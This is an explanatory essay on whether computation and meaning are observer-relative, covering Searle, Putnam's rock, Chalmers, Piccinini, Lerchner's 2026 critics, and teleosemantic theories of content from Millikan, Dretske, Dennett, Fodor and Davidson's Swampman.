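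A common response is that the lowest level of a computation is real and the higher levels are only convenient descriptions. A machine might multiply six by eight through repeated addition, add by operating on binary digits, and at the bottom only change 0s to 1s and back, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that the bottom level needs an interpreter too, because nothing about a voltage makes it a 0. He calls overlooking this interpreter the homunculus fallacy, after the little man who would have to sit in the brain and read its symbols.

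He also concludes that programs as such cause nothing. When a person does long division by following the rules, following them is part of what causes the answer. When a machine does the same sum, the electronics alone cause the answer, and people describe the machine as following rules. In his view, visual systems compute an object's distance only in the sense that nails "compute" how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

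By Searle's later standard, the man in the Chinese room is a poor model of a computer, because he follows rules and no machine does. But this difference does not weaken the Chinese room argument. If the man doesn't understand Chinese even though he grasps the rules and follows them, a machine that doesn't follow rules would seem to have even less basis for understanding it.

### A gate with two readings

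A logic gate with two inputs and one output is the clearest example of an observer's contribution. Bishop and Nasuto take theirs from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. The gate's output is high, at five volts, only when both inputs are high. The table shows the gate's physical behaviour and two ways of reading it.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
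|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes the function AND. On the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The electricity is the same in both cases, and no fact about the gate makes five volts stand for 1.

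The two readings are closer than their names suggest, because they can report the same fact. Suppose the gate controls a bank vault with two keys. Turning a key sends five volts to the gate, and five volts at the output opens the door. Someone who reads high as 1 says that the vault opens only if both keys are turned, while someone who reads low as 1 says that it stays shut if either key is unturned.

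An observer also cannot make the gate compute whatever he likes. There are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. The observer can choose separately for each of the three wires whether high is 1 or 0, which gives eight keys, and these produce eight of the sixteen functions. None of the eight ignores an input, and none is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. This is because one row of the physical table has a different output from the other three, and changing the labels cannot alter that.

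Some circuits compute the same function even if 0 and 1 are swapped on every wire. A full adder takes three binary digits and gives their total as two digits. If all three inputs are high, both outputs are high. With high as 1, three ones add up to three, which is 11 in binary, and with high as 0, three zeros add up to zero. The other cases are also correct under both readings, so the circuit is an adder either way. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that a more complex circuit allows fewer consistent readings, though they insist that the function still depends on which voltages somebody counts as the same value.

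The example applies equally well to brains. A neuron that fires only when two others fire computes AND if firing counts as 1, and OR if firing counts as 0. Searle does not infer from this that the brain's states have no meaning of their own, because he thinks the brain gets its meaning from something other than computing. So the example cannot show that a computer's states have no meaning of their own, only that any such meaning does not come from the labels.

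### Walls, rocks and what would have happened

Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's formal structure. A big enough wall, he added, is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Hilary Putnam, who had done much to establish the computer model of the mind in the 1960s, had already proved something similar in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem states that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. An open system is one exposed to outside influences, such as a rock in sunlight.

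Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Because light and other influences keep changing it slightly, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam divides the time into seven one-minute stretches. He lets "A" stand for all the physical states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh stretches, and "B" for all those in the others. By this definition the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton's table requires. With a different grouping, the rock would realise a different automaton over the same seven minutes.

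This version covers automata that take no input. If an automaton has inputs and outputs, the system must have matching ones, but Putnam argues that what happens between input and output doesn't further limit which automaton the system realises. In the passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, he concludes that functionalism, the view that mental states are states of functional organisation, "would imply behaviourism". Bishop builds on the theorem to argue that running the right program isn't enough for consciousness, because if it were, rocks and clouds would be conscious too.

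The rock in Putnam's proof contributes little to the computation, because a person must work out the automaton's whole run before writing down the key that matches the rock's states to the automaton's. For the same reason, nobody could use Searle's wall as a word processor to write a letter.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers explained precisely what Putnam's key is missing. An automaton's table lists what happens from every state, including those that a particular run never reaches. So a physical system implements the automaton only if certain counterfactuals are true of it, such as "if it had been in this state, it would have gone on to that one". Putnam's key covers only what the rock actually did. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it would have entered physical states that belong to neither A nor B, and the key would not cover what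 came next.

Chalmers also found that this requirement is not enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of different states, and a dial, which has many positions and stays in whichever one it is put. By matching combinations of clock state and dial position to the states of an automaton, one can make all the counterfactual claims true for any automaton without inputs. Many ordinary objects probably contain parts that could serve as a clock and a dial. He therefore added that the states must have parts. A system that implements a program with a thousand memory cells, for example, must have a thousand separate components that affect one another as the program requires. A computer running WordStar has the components that program requires, which a wall almost certainly lacks.

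Chalmers's conditions rule out the claim that everything computes everything, but they don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. Both readings yield true counterfactual claims about every combination of inputs, so by his standard the gate implements both functions.

Searle had expected this kind of answer. He said that a tighter definition of computation, with causal relations among program states, could probably block the result about walls, but that syntax would still depend on an observer. But if "computation" just means a certain pattern of causes and effects, then whether a system computes is as much a fact about it as whether a heart pumps. Searle can reply, as with the chairs, that a pattern is not yet a computation. The disagreement is then largely about the word "computation". A functionalist may accept Searle's use of the word and still say that minds depend on the pattern.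 The 1990 argument does not count against that view, so Searle would have to return to the Chinese room argument.

### What a mechanism is for

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini tries to distinguish things that compute from things that merely share a structure with a computation. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule that does not depend on what the states are made of. The states may be voltages or positions of cogs, as long as the mechanism can distinguish them. A stomach does not compute, because its function is to digest food. A system with a function can also fail to perform it. A calculator with a faulty chip can get a sum wrong, but Putnam's rock cannot make a mistake, because the key that matches it to a computation was made to fit it.

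*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* explains that, on Piccinini's account, the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary but the grouping of physical states under them is not. If a gate responds to 4.8 volts exactly as it does to 5.1, those voltages belong in the same group, whatever people call it.

Bishop and Nasuto reply that natural selection favours mechanisms that do something useful but does not settle which computational description of them is correct. They cite the AND/OR gate, but it is poor evidence because both readings group the voltages in the same way. A device with three voltage levels, of a kind the philosopher Oron Shagrir has discussed, is better evidence. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. The device computes AND if only the high level counts as 1, and OR if the middle level does too. These two readings group the voltages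 differently, though in both 1 stands for the higher voltages.

Piccinini can look at what the device does in the larger mechanism. If the next component responds only to the high level, the first grouping applies. If it responds to anything above low, the second does. Sometimes nothing in the mechanism may favour either grouping, but even then it doesn't follow that the function depends on who is looking. The device could have both functions, just as one woman can be both an aunt and a cousin without either being a matter of interpretation.

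Piccinini's notion of function still leaves some dependence on people. He takes the function of an organism's part to be a stable contribution to the organism's goals, such as survival. An artifact's function comes from what it contributes to the goals of the organisms that make or use it. A laptop is therefore a computer partly because of people's purposes, though not because of how anyone interprets it. If a brain computes, it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes to do so.

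Searle would reject this account of function, even for organs, because he holds that functions are always observer-relative. In 1990 he said that hearts intrinsically pump blood. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) he added that calling this the heart's function presupposes that life and survival are worth having. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, he wrote, the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be a better one.

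This view commits Searle to denying that hearts or brains have intrinsic ends, though people have purposes in the ordinary sense because they want things. He therefore cannot exempt the brain from step 2 by saying that thinking is what brains are for, and he does not try to. In the *Scientific American* article, he says instead that specific biological processes cause mental states. His example is that at least some kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus in response to angiotensin II. He says a computer simulation of those neurons would no more produce thirst than a simulation of digestion would digest a pizza.

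This gives him a contrast between brains and programs but not yet between brains and computers, since a computer is also a physical object with causal powers. He admits that science knows little about how brains produce mental states, so he cannot list the powers that a computer would have to lack. A 2010 experiment that Bishop and Nasuto describe suggests that living neurons are not enough. A team that included Nasuto connected cultured rat neurons to a small mobile robot, which sent the cells signals from its surroundings and moved in response to their activity. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding or independent agency, and infer that a mind needs the self-maintaining organisation of a whole organism. The culture may also have shown neither because it was too small and simple.

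An Aristotelian who borrows Searle's 1990 argument has to leave out Searle's view of function, and so loses the easiest answer to Piccinini. If organs have natural functions, and judging distances is part of what the visual cortex is for, then the brain may well compute in its own right, while a laptop computes for its owner. That would still be a difference between brains and computers, but Searle denies that brains intrinsically compute. No conclusion about meaning would follow from this difference either, because Piccinini defines computation without reference to what the states are about.

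### The mapmaker and his critics in 2025 and 2026

*The Abstraction Fallacy*, which Alexander Lerchner posted in March, was the restatement that attracted the most attention in 2026. Lerchner states that the findings do not reflect the views of his employer, Google DeepMind, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner starts from the usual definition of implementation. A physical system goes from state *p* to state *p′* by the laws of physics, and an algorithm goes from state *A* to state *A′* by its rules. The system implements the algorithm if there is a mapping *f* such that *f(p) = A* and *f(p′) = A′*. Lerchner argues that *A* is a concept, such as "red", that a living being has drawn from experience, and that *f* is an association in that being's mind. He calls this being the mapmaker because "observer"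 suggests someone who only looks on.

He thinks people confuse a physical state with the symbol assigned to it. A transistor settles at a stable voltage by physics alone. Treating that voltage as one of a finite set of symbols is a further act, which he calls alphabetisation. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker, who assigns the symbols, has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol. He also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key, the series is a melody, with another it is the same melody backwards, and with a third it is a stream of share prices. He concludes that computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker and therefore cannot produce one.

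This argument depends mostly on how *A* is defined. If the states of an algorithm are concepts in somebody's mind, then computation needs a mind by definition. But Chalmers takes them to be positions in a pattern of causes and effects, in which case *f* is a match between two structures, and the match exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. The melody case also describes only a single run, as Putnam's proof did, and leaves out what the device would have done if someone had changed one of the voltages.

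In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai centre their reply on that last point. They contrast relabelling a system with intervening on it. Relabelling a gate changes only the names of its voltages, but forcing one input to five volts may change the output, and that effect does not depend on the names. They argue that a claim about a system's causes, unlike a label, can be wrong, because it predicts effects that may fail to appear.

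Ma and Kanai illustrate the difference with a Hopfield network, whose simple units influence one another until the network settles into one of several stored patterns. If someone disturbs a single unit, the network either corrects the error or moves to another pattern, whatever anyone calls the units. A lookup table that stores the network's answers can give the same outputs, but disturbing its parts does not produce this behaviour. They count the organisation that produces it as a computational property that the network has in itself.

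Ma and Kanai concede that scientists have to decide where a system begins and ends and which of its variables to consider, because the system itself does not determine these choices. They claim only that experiments can show such a choice to be a bad one. They also accept that their view may seem a different theory to readers who reserve the word "computation" for symbols with an outside interpreter. Searle's claim would then remain true of computation in his sense.

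Frances Egan makes a similar argument about vision in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. She holds that when scientists describe a visual system as computing a mathematical function, they give an idealised description of the real causal organisation that lets an organism detect edges. Searle's nail is a fair challenge, because an equation also describes how far a nail goes into a board. One answer is that a model of vision breaks the calculation into steps and assigns them to parts of the visual system, which researchers can check by interfering with those parts. A nail has no parts that correspond to the steps of a calculation.

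The strictness of the rules for implementing a computation also affects claims about what a system represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), which uses deep neural networks as its main example, warns that looser rules may allow too many such claims. If almost any mapping from a network's activity to a computation were acceptable, a researcher could find representations of nearly anything in the network.

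However, strict rules do not turn structure into meaning. A Hopfield network's stored patterns may exist independently of any observer without being about anything, and Ma and Kanai do not claim otherwise. Their two requirements for a computational theory of consciousness leave open whether a system's purposes or its relations to its environment also help determine what it computes. So Searle's third axiom could be true even if he was wrong about physics.

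Lerchner concedes more about meaning than Searle did. *The Abstraction Fallacy* repeats Searle's objection that a robot's sensors only deliver more symbols to its program. Yet Lerchner agrees that a computer with sensors and limbs solves the "referential aspect" of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols connect with the things they stand for. He says it still lacks experience. A defender of step 2 who relies on Lerchner has to explain why a robot's state has only derived meaning if it refers to a cup but involves no experience of one.

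## Whether evolution gives brain states their meaning, 1981 to 1996

Before Searle argued that functions are always observer-relative, other philosophers had developed an account on which they are not. They agreed with Aristotle that a heart is for pumping blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but they explained this by natural selection instead of his natures and substantial forms. Their account could help a defender of the final-cause argument because it gives the brain a purpose that no maker imposed, without requiring Aristotle's metaphysics. But it makes that purpose depend on the past, and it isn't obvious that a thing's past belongs to its own nature.

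### Purposes from copying

Larry Wright made an influential attempt to define function in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to circulate blood, for example, because that is why animals have hearts. But the definition also covers cases where nobody would speak of a function. If a man grabs a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip stays in place because it conducts electricity through him, so conducting electricity counts as the grip's function. The definition also leaves it unclear how a thing could have a function and fail to perform it.

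Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function deals with failure. Her full definition takes up two chapters of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In outline, an item has the proper function of doing something if three conditions hold:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items, either directly or by way of something like genes.
2. Some of those earlier items did the thing in question.
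3. Their doing it helps to explain why copies of them exist.

A boy's heart meets these conditions for pumping blood, since his genes are copies of genes that earlier hearts helped to pass on by pumping. Those hearts also thumped, but the noise didn't help anyone survive, so thumping isn't their function. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *for* pumping, while the thumping merely came with it.

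The three conditions don't require the boy's own heart to pump. If a defect prevents it from pumping, pumping is still its function, so it is malfunctioning. Millikan explains that her definition depends on an item's history and not merely on what the item is now disposed to do.

Millikan's account, unlike Aristotle's argument, doesn't depend on regularity. Nearly all sperm fail to reach an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function because only the sperm that did so left descendants. She calls the conditions in which earlier items performed their function "Normal", with a capital letter, however rare those conditions are. Functions can also be lost. Penguins' ancestors flew, but flight is no longer a function of a penguin's flippers, so some philosophers count only recent selection when deciding what something's function is.

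Most human thoughts, such as the thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, are too new to have been useful to anyone's ancestors. Millikan answers that a mechanism with a long history can give functions to its new products. An octopus, for example, has a mechanism for changing its skin to match its surroundings. The pattern on its skin today may never have occurred before, but it has the derived function of hiding the octopus on this particular patch of seabed. Millikan treats new thoughts the same way, as products of mechanisms for learning and thinking that have their own history of selection. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that critics who think Millikan's theory cannot handle new contents have misunderstood this part of it.

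Searle thought that talk of functions presupposes the value of survival, but Millikan's conditions do not mention it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, regardless of what anyone values. Searle could still refuse to call this a function, but that would make little difference. Millikan has called argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless", and is more interested in which notions of function are clear and useful.

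A harder problem for the final-cause argument is that tools can also have proper functions. A factory keeps making a certain corkscrew because earlier ones opened bottles. So having a proper function does not separate organisms from machines. A defender can answer that people chose the corkscrew and nobody chose the heart, but must then explain why that affects meaning.

### The frog and the pellet

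A theory of meaning has to allow for mistakes, but if a state represented whatever caused it, mistakes would be impossible. Suppose a woman glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused her "cat" state, that state would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and she would be right. The same would be true of any other mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Teleosemantics avoids it by distinguishing what a state is supposed to correspond to from what happens to trigger it.

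Millikan finds the meaning of a signal by looking at whatever uses it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. Running into a tree helps against leopards, so the first call means that there is a leopard, and giving it when there isn't one is a false alarm. Millikan applies the same analysis inside a single animal, where one part of the nervous system produces a state and another part uses it.

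The frog became the standard test case. It snaps its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes, which usually gets it a meal, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed by an experimenter. Some state in its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about what that state means. The table shows what four proposals imply about the pellet and about a small, dark, edible beetle that crawls past.

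| Proposed meaning | Reason for it | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? | Is it wrong about the beetle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Flies were what frogs usually caught this way | Yes | Yes |
| Frog food | Snapping helped earlier frogs only when it fed them | Yes | No |
| Small, dark, moving thing | This is what the frog's eye responds to | No | No |
| Small, dark, moving food | All of these properties helped to bring about the selection | Yes | No |

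Jerry Fodor, who had devised a teleological theory and soon rejected it, argued that natural selection cannot decide between such proposals. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's habitat was a fly, a frog that snapped at such things also snapped at flies, and did equally well under either description. A common reply is that the two descriptions name different causes, as "pumping" and "thumping" do for the heart.

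Karen Neander, an Australian philosopher who defended teleosemantics, pointed out that this reply is not enough. A heart's pumping helped and its thumping didn't, but in the frog's case both properties helped, because earlier frogs got food by responding to small, dark, moving things. She compared this to a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and no single one is obviously *the* function.

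Millikan picks the link that the signal-using part of the frog depends on. The prey-catching system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is food there. One objection is that success also depended on other conditions, since a snap did not help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was waiting nearby. If the meaning included everything needed for success, the state would mean something absurdly detailed about uninfected food and absent crows.

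Paul Pietroski raised a related objection in 1992 using an invented species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in this state and climb a hill every dawn to look at the red sun. This keeps them out of the valley while their predators, the snorf, are hunting, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and no kimu has ever had a thought about red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan accepts the result about the kimu and replies that what a state means need not be its visible cause. For example, a tortoise can recognise something as food although it cannot see nutritional value.

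Neander later developed the opposite answer, that a perceptual state means what the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrition, so it cannot have been selected for responding to nutrition. On her account, the frog is right about the pellet because the pellet is small, dark and moving. The frog can still be wrong in other ways. With a damaged thalamus, for example, it will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. But her theory has a narrower scope than Millikan's. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's 2017 book covers only low-level cognition that does not involve concepts, which leaves out nearly all the thoughts that the final-cause argument is about.

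Some defenders accept that the frog's state has no single meaning. Papineau has suggested that contents are indefinite in animals without separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett does not consider the indefiniteness a problem in the frog's case. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists indefiniteness of function as the main objection to these theories. But the frog's evolutionary history does not depend on how psychologists or philosophers choose to describe the frog, so even an indefinite meaning could be independent of observers. The objection is more serious for human thought, because someone who thinks about flies can think separately about small dark things and about frog food.

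Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a broader version of this worry, arguing that teleosemantics explains only a relation between an animal's states and the world that falls short of full-blown content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, answer that this objection conflates the demand that contents be true or false with the demand for intensionality, which is that contents distinguish between two descriptions even when both fit the same things. The frog's state can occur when there is no food, so it seems to meet the first demand, even if selection alone does not make it meet the second.

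### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske wanted to explain the meaning of brain states by learning, where Millikan had appealed to ancestors. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he analysed a relation he later called indicating. An event indicates a state of affairs if, under the right background conditions, the event never happens without it. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. But if people started making doorbell buttons out of nuts, and squirrels pressed them, the ring would no longer indicate a visitor.

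A state cannot indicate something falsely. If a squirrel sets off a doorbell, the ring doesn't indicate a person. So in 1986 Dretske added the idea of function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can have that function even when it fails to perform it, just as a fuel gauge can have the function of showing how much petrol is left even when its needle is stuck.

He tested this on bacteria that live in the sea and die in water with too much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This looks like a mistake in nature if the magnets' job is to indicate the direction of oxygen-poor water, because they have failed to do it. But Dretske saw that their job could also be described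 as indicating the local magnetic field, in which case they have done it perfectly and the bacteria are merely unlucky.

Dretske thought that an animal capable of learning would be different. Suppose the smell of a fox sets off an inner state in a rabbit. The rabbit escapes whenever it runs, and experience strengthens the connection between the state and running. Later it learns to enter the same state when it hears a certain rustle, and then a jay's alarm. The rabbit can keep learning new signs, but they are all signs of a fox, so the state's job is to indicate foxes rather than smells or rustles. On this account, learning "recruits" the state to control movement because of what it indicates, and the state gets its job from that recruitment.

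Critics found several weaknesses in this proposal. Barry Loewer noted that learning ends at death, so the list of signs for any actual rabbit is finite, and the state might mean "one of these signs". Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period, though a mistake during that period would help to form the meaning and the same mistake afterwards would be an error. Dretske's proposal also implied that inborn states represent nothing. Dennett's counterexample was the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its job, he argued, trial and error over generations should be able to do so too. In 1988 Dretske conceded that a state can have content without learning, but he still required learning for content that explains what an animal does.

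### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's own challenge began with a conversation with Fodor in 1985 about how mental states can be mistaken. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, the coin tester in a vending machine, which sometimes accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived meaning. Dennett decided that this was the real disagreement between them, and made the coin tester the centre of "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987).

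An American company makes a coin tester that goes into a physical state, Q, when someone puts in a US quarter. Some metal discs also produce Q, and these cases count as errors only because the company wanted to detect quarters. Someone then ships the tester to Panama, where customers put in quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and these coins also produce Q. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

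Dennett asks what the state means the first time a customer in Panama puts in a balboa. He says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the tester because it would detect balboas, the machine correctly detects one on its first day. If the tester arrived through a shipping mistake, that first acceptance means nothing, although later ones may mean something once people in Panama decide to use it. Searle and Fodor could accept all of this, because they see it as only a question of how to talk about a machine.

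Believers in intrinsic meaning would not accept the same treatment of a person. Dennett imagines a man named Jones who travels to a planet with no horses but with schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones sees one and has a thought he would express as "There is a horse." Believers in intrinsic meaning hold that he is in fact either wrongly thinking of a horse or rightly thinking of a schmorse, or perhaps neither, and that no interpreter's choice settles which. Dennett treats Jones exactly as he treats the coin tester, holding that there is no deeper fact about what Jones's states mean once one has described his past, his surroundings and what those states are useful for.

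To defend this, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the year 2401 and plans to spend the intervening four centuries asleep in a refrigerated capsule. The capsule needs power and protection, and a fixed site might end up in the way of a road, so the sleeper has it put inside a giant mobile robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots on similar missions, perhaps by forming alliances. Since the sleeper cannot give it instructions, it has to set its own lesser goals. Some may take a century to achieve, and some may turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might even talk it out of its mission. On Fodor's view, the robot would still have no meaning of its own, because it exists only to protect someone else.

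Dennett then turns the case against people, using Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes:

1. If existing to serve something else's ends makes a thing's meaning derived, the robot's states have only derived meaning, however capable the robot is.
2. Natural selection shaped human beings as means of preserving genes, much as the sleeper designed the robot as a means of preserving himself.
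3. So human thoughts have only derived meaning too.

On this argument, a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. Dennett admits that this is embarrassing, since genes don't want anything and their "selfishness" is a metaphor. He replies that the regress of meaning has to stop somewhere, and that it should stop in a process that does not represent anything. He says that if anything deserves to be called original, it is natural selection, which produces designs that have good reasons behind them, though nobody thought of those reasons. He has kept to this position, and in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* he credits the theory of natural selection with joining the world of physics to the world of meaning and purpose.

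The argument relies on a broader sense of "derived" than the five-step argument, in which derived meaning comes from *someone's* use or interpretation. Natural selection, unlike the sleeper, is not a person. A defender can therefore agree that evolution explains how people came to have meaningful thoughts and still call those thoughts intrinsically meaningful, because a thought's origin does not determine whether its meaning depends on an interpreter.

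The same distinction makes the robot harder for the defender to dismiss. The sleeper is unconscious for four hundred years, so nobody interprets the robot's states, including the one that helps it find water in the year 2250. The defender has to say that a purpose somebody had centuries earlier is enough to keep all the robot's meanings derived. But on Aquinas's account of natural things, something made for a purpose can still have an end of its own. Dennett's robot is therefore better evidence against step 2 than against intrinsic meaning in human beings.

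Dretske's reaction to the robot was also awkward for step 2. In 1985 he had praised Searle's attack on artificial intelligence and said that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. But he told Dennett in correspondence that people could in principle build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. When the robot is new, its states have only the functions that engineers assigned them, but after some years of learning from its surroundings, they could have functions that nobody assigned. On Dretske's view, then, a machine needs the right history to have meaning of its own, and an artifact can acquire that history. It therefore matters which kinds of machine training count as learning or selection.

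### Fodor and Searle reply

Fodor found appeals to evolution "thoroughly unsatisfying" and tried to explain error without them. In his example, a man mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". Both horses and cows can make him say the word, but Fodor thought that cows do so only because horses do and because cows can look like horses. If horses did not cause the word, cows would not either, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped doing so. The word therefore means horse, and the man makes an error when he applies it to a cow.

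Fodor's test does not mention brains or living things, but it explains why he could treat the coin tester differently. The tester responds to a coin's size, weight and material. Quarters and good enough counterfeits both produce state Q through those properties, so neither one's connection to Q depends on the other's, and nothing in the machine makes Q mean "quarter". But a more sophisticated machine might pass the test, and Fodor would then need another reason to deny that its states have meaning.

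Dennett doubted that people always pass it. A man who cannot tell horses from certain lookalikes may have a state that means "horse or lookalike", unless Fodor can say what the man's ability to recognise horses is *for*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty. Fodor's theory refers to an "intact" thinker, presumably one whose mind works properly, and explaining what "working properly" means may bring back the functions he wanted to avoid.

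Searle rejected the comparison between evolution and an engineer. In *The Construction of Social Reality* he credits Darwin with removing purpose from the account of how species arose. He holds that natural selection has no aims to pass on, so talk of what Mother Nature "wanted" is as-if intentionality and cannot make real thoughts derivative. This is a fair answer to the claim that people inherit their meanings from their genes, but it doesn't explain what gives human thoughts their meaning. Searle explains that by appealing to consciousness and the biology of the brain.

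Searle also holds that people know from their own point of view what they mean. This is persuasive when the choice is between thinking of a horse and thinking of a house, but less so for Jones, who has never heard of schmorses and cannot tell them from horses. In 1992 Searle added that a state has real intentionality only if its owner could become conscious of it. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), calls this insistence dogmatic. She asks what would be wrong with calling a relation between a state and the world intentionality if it were just like ordinary aboutness in every other way.

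### Swampman

If meaning depends on history, two people could be physically identical and yet only one of them would have thoughts. Millikan drew this conclusion in 1984. She imagined a cosmic accident in which stray molecules form an exact double of the reader, and wrote that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong.

The best-known version comes from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference. But Davidson says Swampman cannot recognise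 anyone, because he has never met anyone. Nor can he mean "house" by the sound "house", because he did not learn it in the presence of houses. Davidson does not see how Swampman can have any thoughts.

Davidson and Millikan reach similar conclusions, but Davidson is concerned that Swampman has no personal past, while Millikan is more concerned that he has no ancestors. This difference affects how long Swampman would remain without thoughts. In a footnote, Davidson allows that an object made by accident or by artifice could come to think. On his view, Swampman needs time to have dealings with houses and friends. Dretske's account would also let Swampman acquire meanings by learning. This is harder on Millikan's account, because learning gives functions to new states only if the learning mechanisms already have functions, and Swampman's have none.

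Millikan argues in her 1996 paper that this is more than a dispute about the word "thinking". A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of copies and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Human psychology generalises across people for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson only because he happens to have the same inner structure. One can infer from humans in general that Davidson probably salivates, and from Davidson that Swampman does too. But Millikan sees no causal connection between humans in general and Swampman that would let one science study both. Accidental assemblies of molecules can take any form, including that of a starfish or the Eiffel Tower, and nothing makes the ones that resemble people a natural group.

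This argument shows that Swampman is not human in the biologist's sense, but it doesn't settle whether he thinks, since a thinking creature from another planet wouldn't be human either. Millikan therefore needs her further argument about purpose, which rests on the principle that an activity "is not thinking if it exists for no purpose at all". None of Swampman's organs works properly or improperly, since none has a proper function. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she writes, that is as much its function as thinking. Since nothing makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think.

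That principle closely resembles the Aristotelian claim that meaning requires an intrinsic end. Millikan's reason for the principle is better than Feser's parallel, because she uses function to explain how a thought can be wrong. But someone with another explanation of error, such as Fodor's, need not accept the principle.

Many philosophers think that Swampman refutes teleosemantics. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who favour scientific explanations of the mind, which found that this problem was the main thing keeping them from accepting the theory. Swampman would answer questions, avoid cars and flinch from a flame, and the physical causes inside him would be the same as in Davidson. If sciences should classify things by their causal powers, as Fodor argued, then psychology should group Swampman's states with Davidson's. Defenders of teleosemantics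 answer that biology does not always classify things by their causal powers. A dialysis patient's kidneys cannot do what healthy kidneys do, but doctors still call them kidneys.

Consciousness makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the body's physical state at that moment. Then if Davidson was seeing something red when the lightning struck, Swampman has an experience of red as well. It would seem to him that something red was in front of him, and that experience already appears to be about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion in 1995 by making consciousness depend on history too, so that Swampman experiences nothing. This view is consistent, but it implies that a newly formed Swampman who put his hand in a fire would scream without feeling pain.

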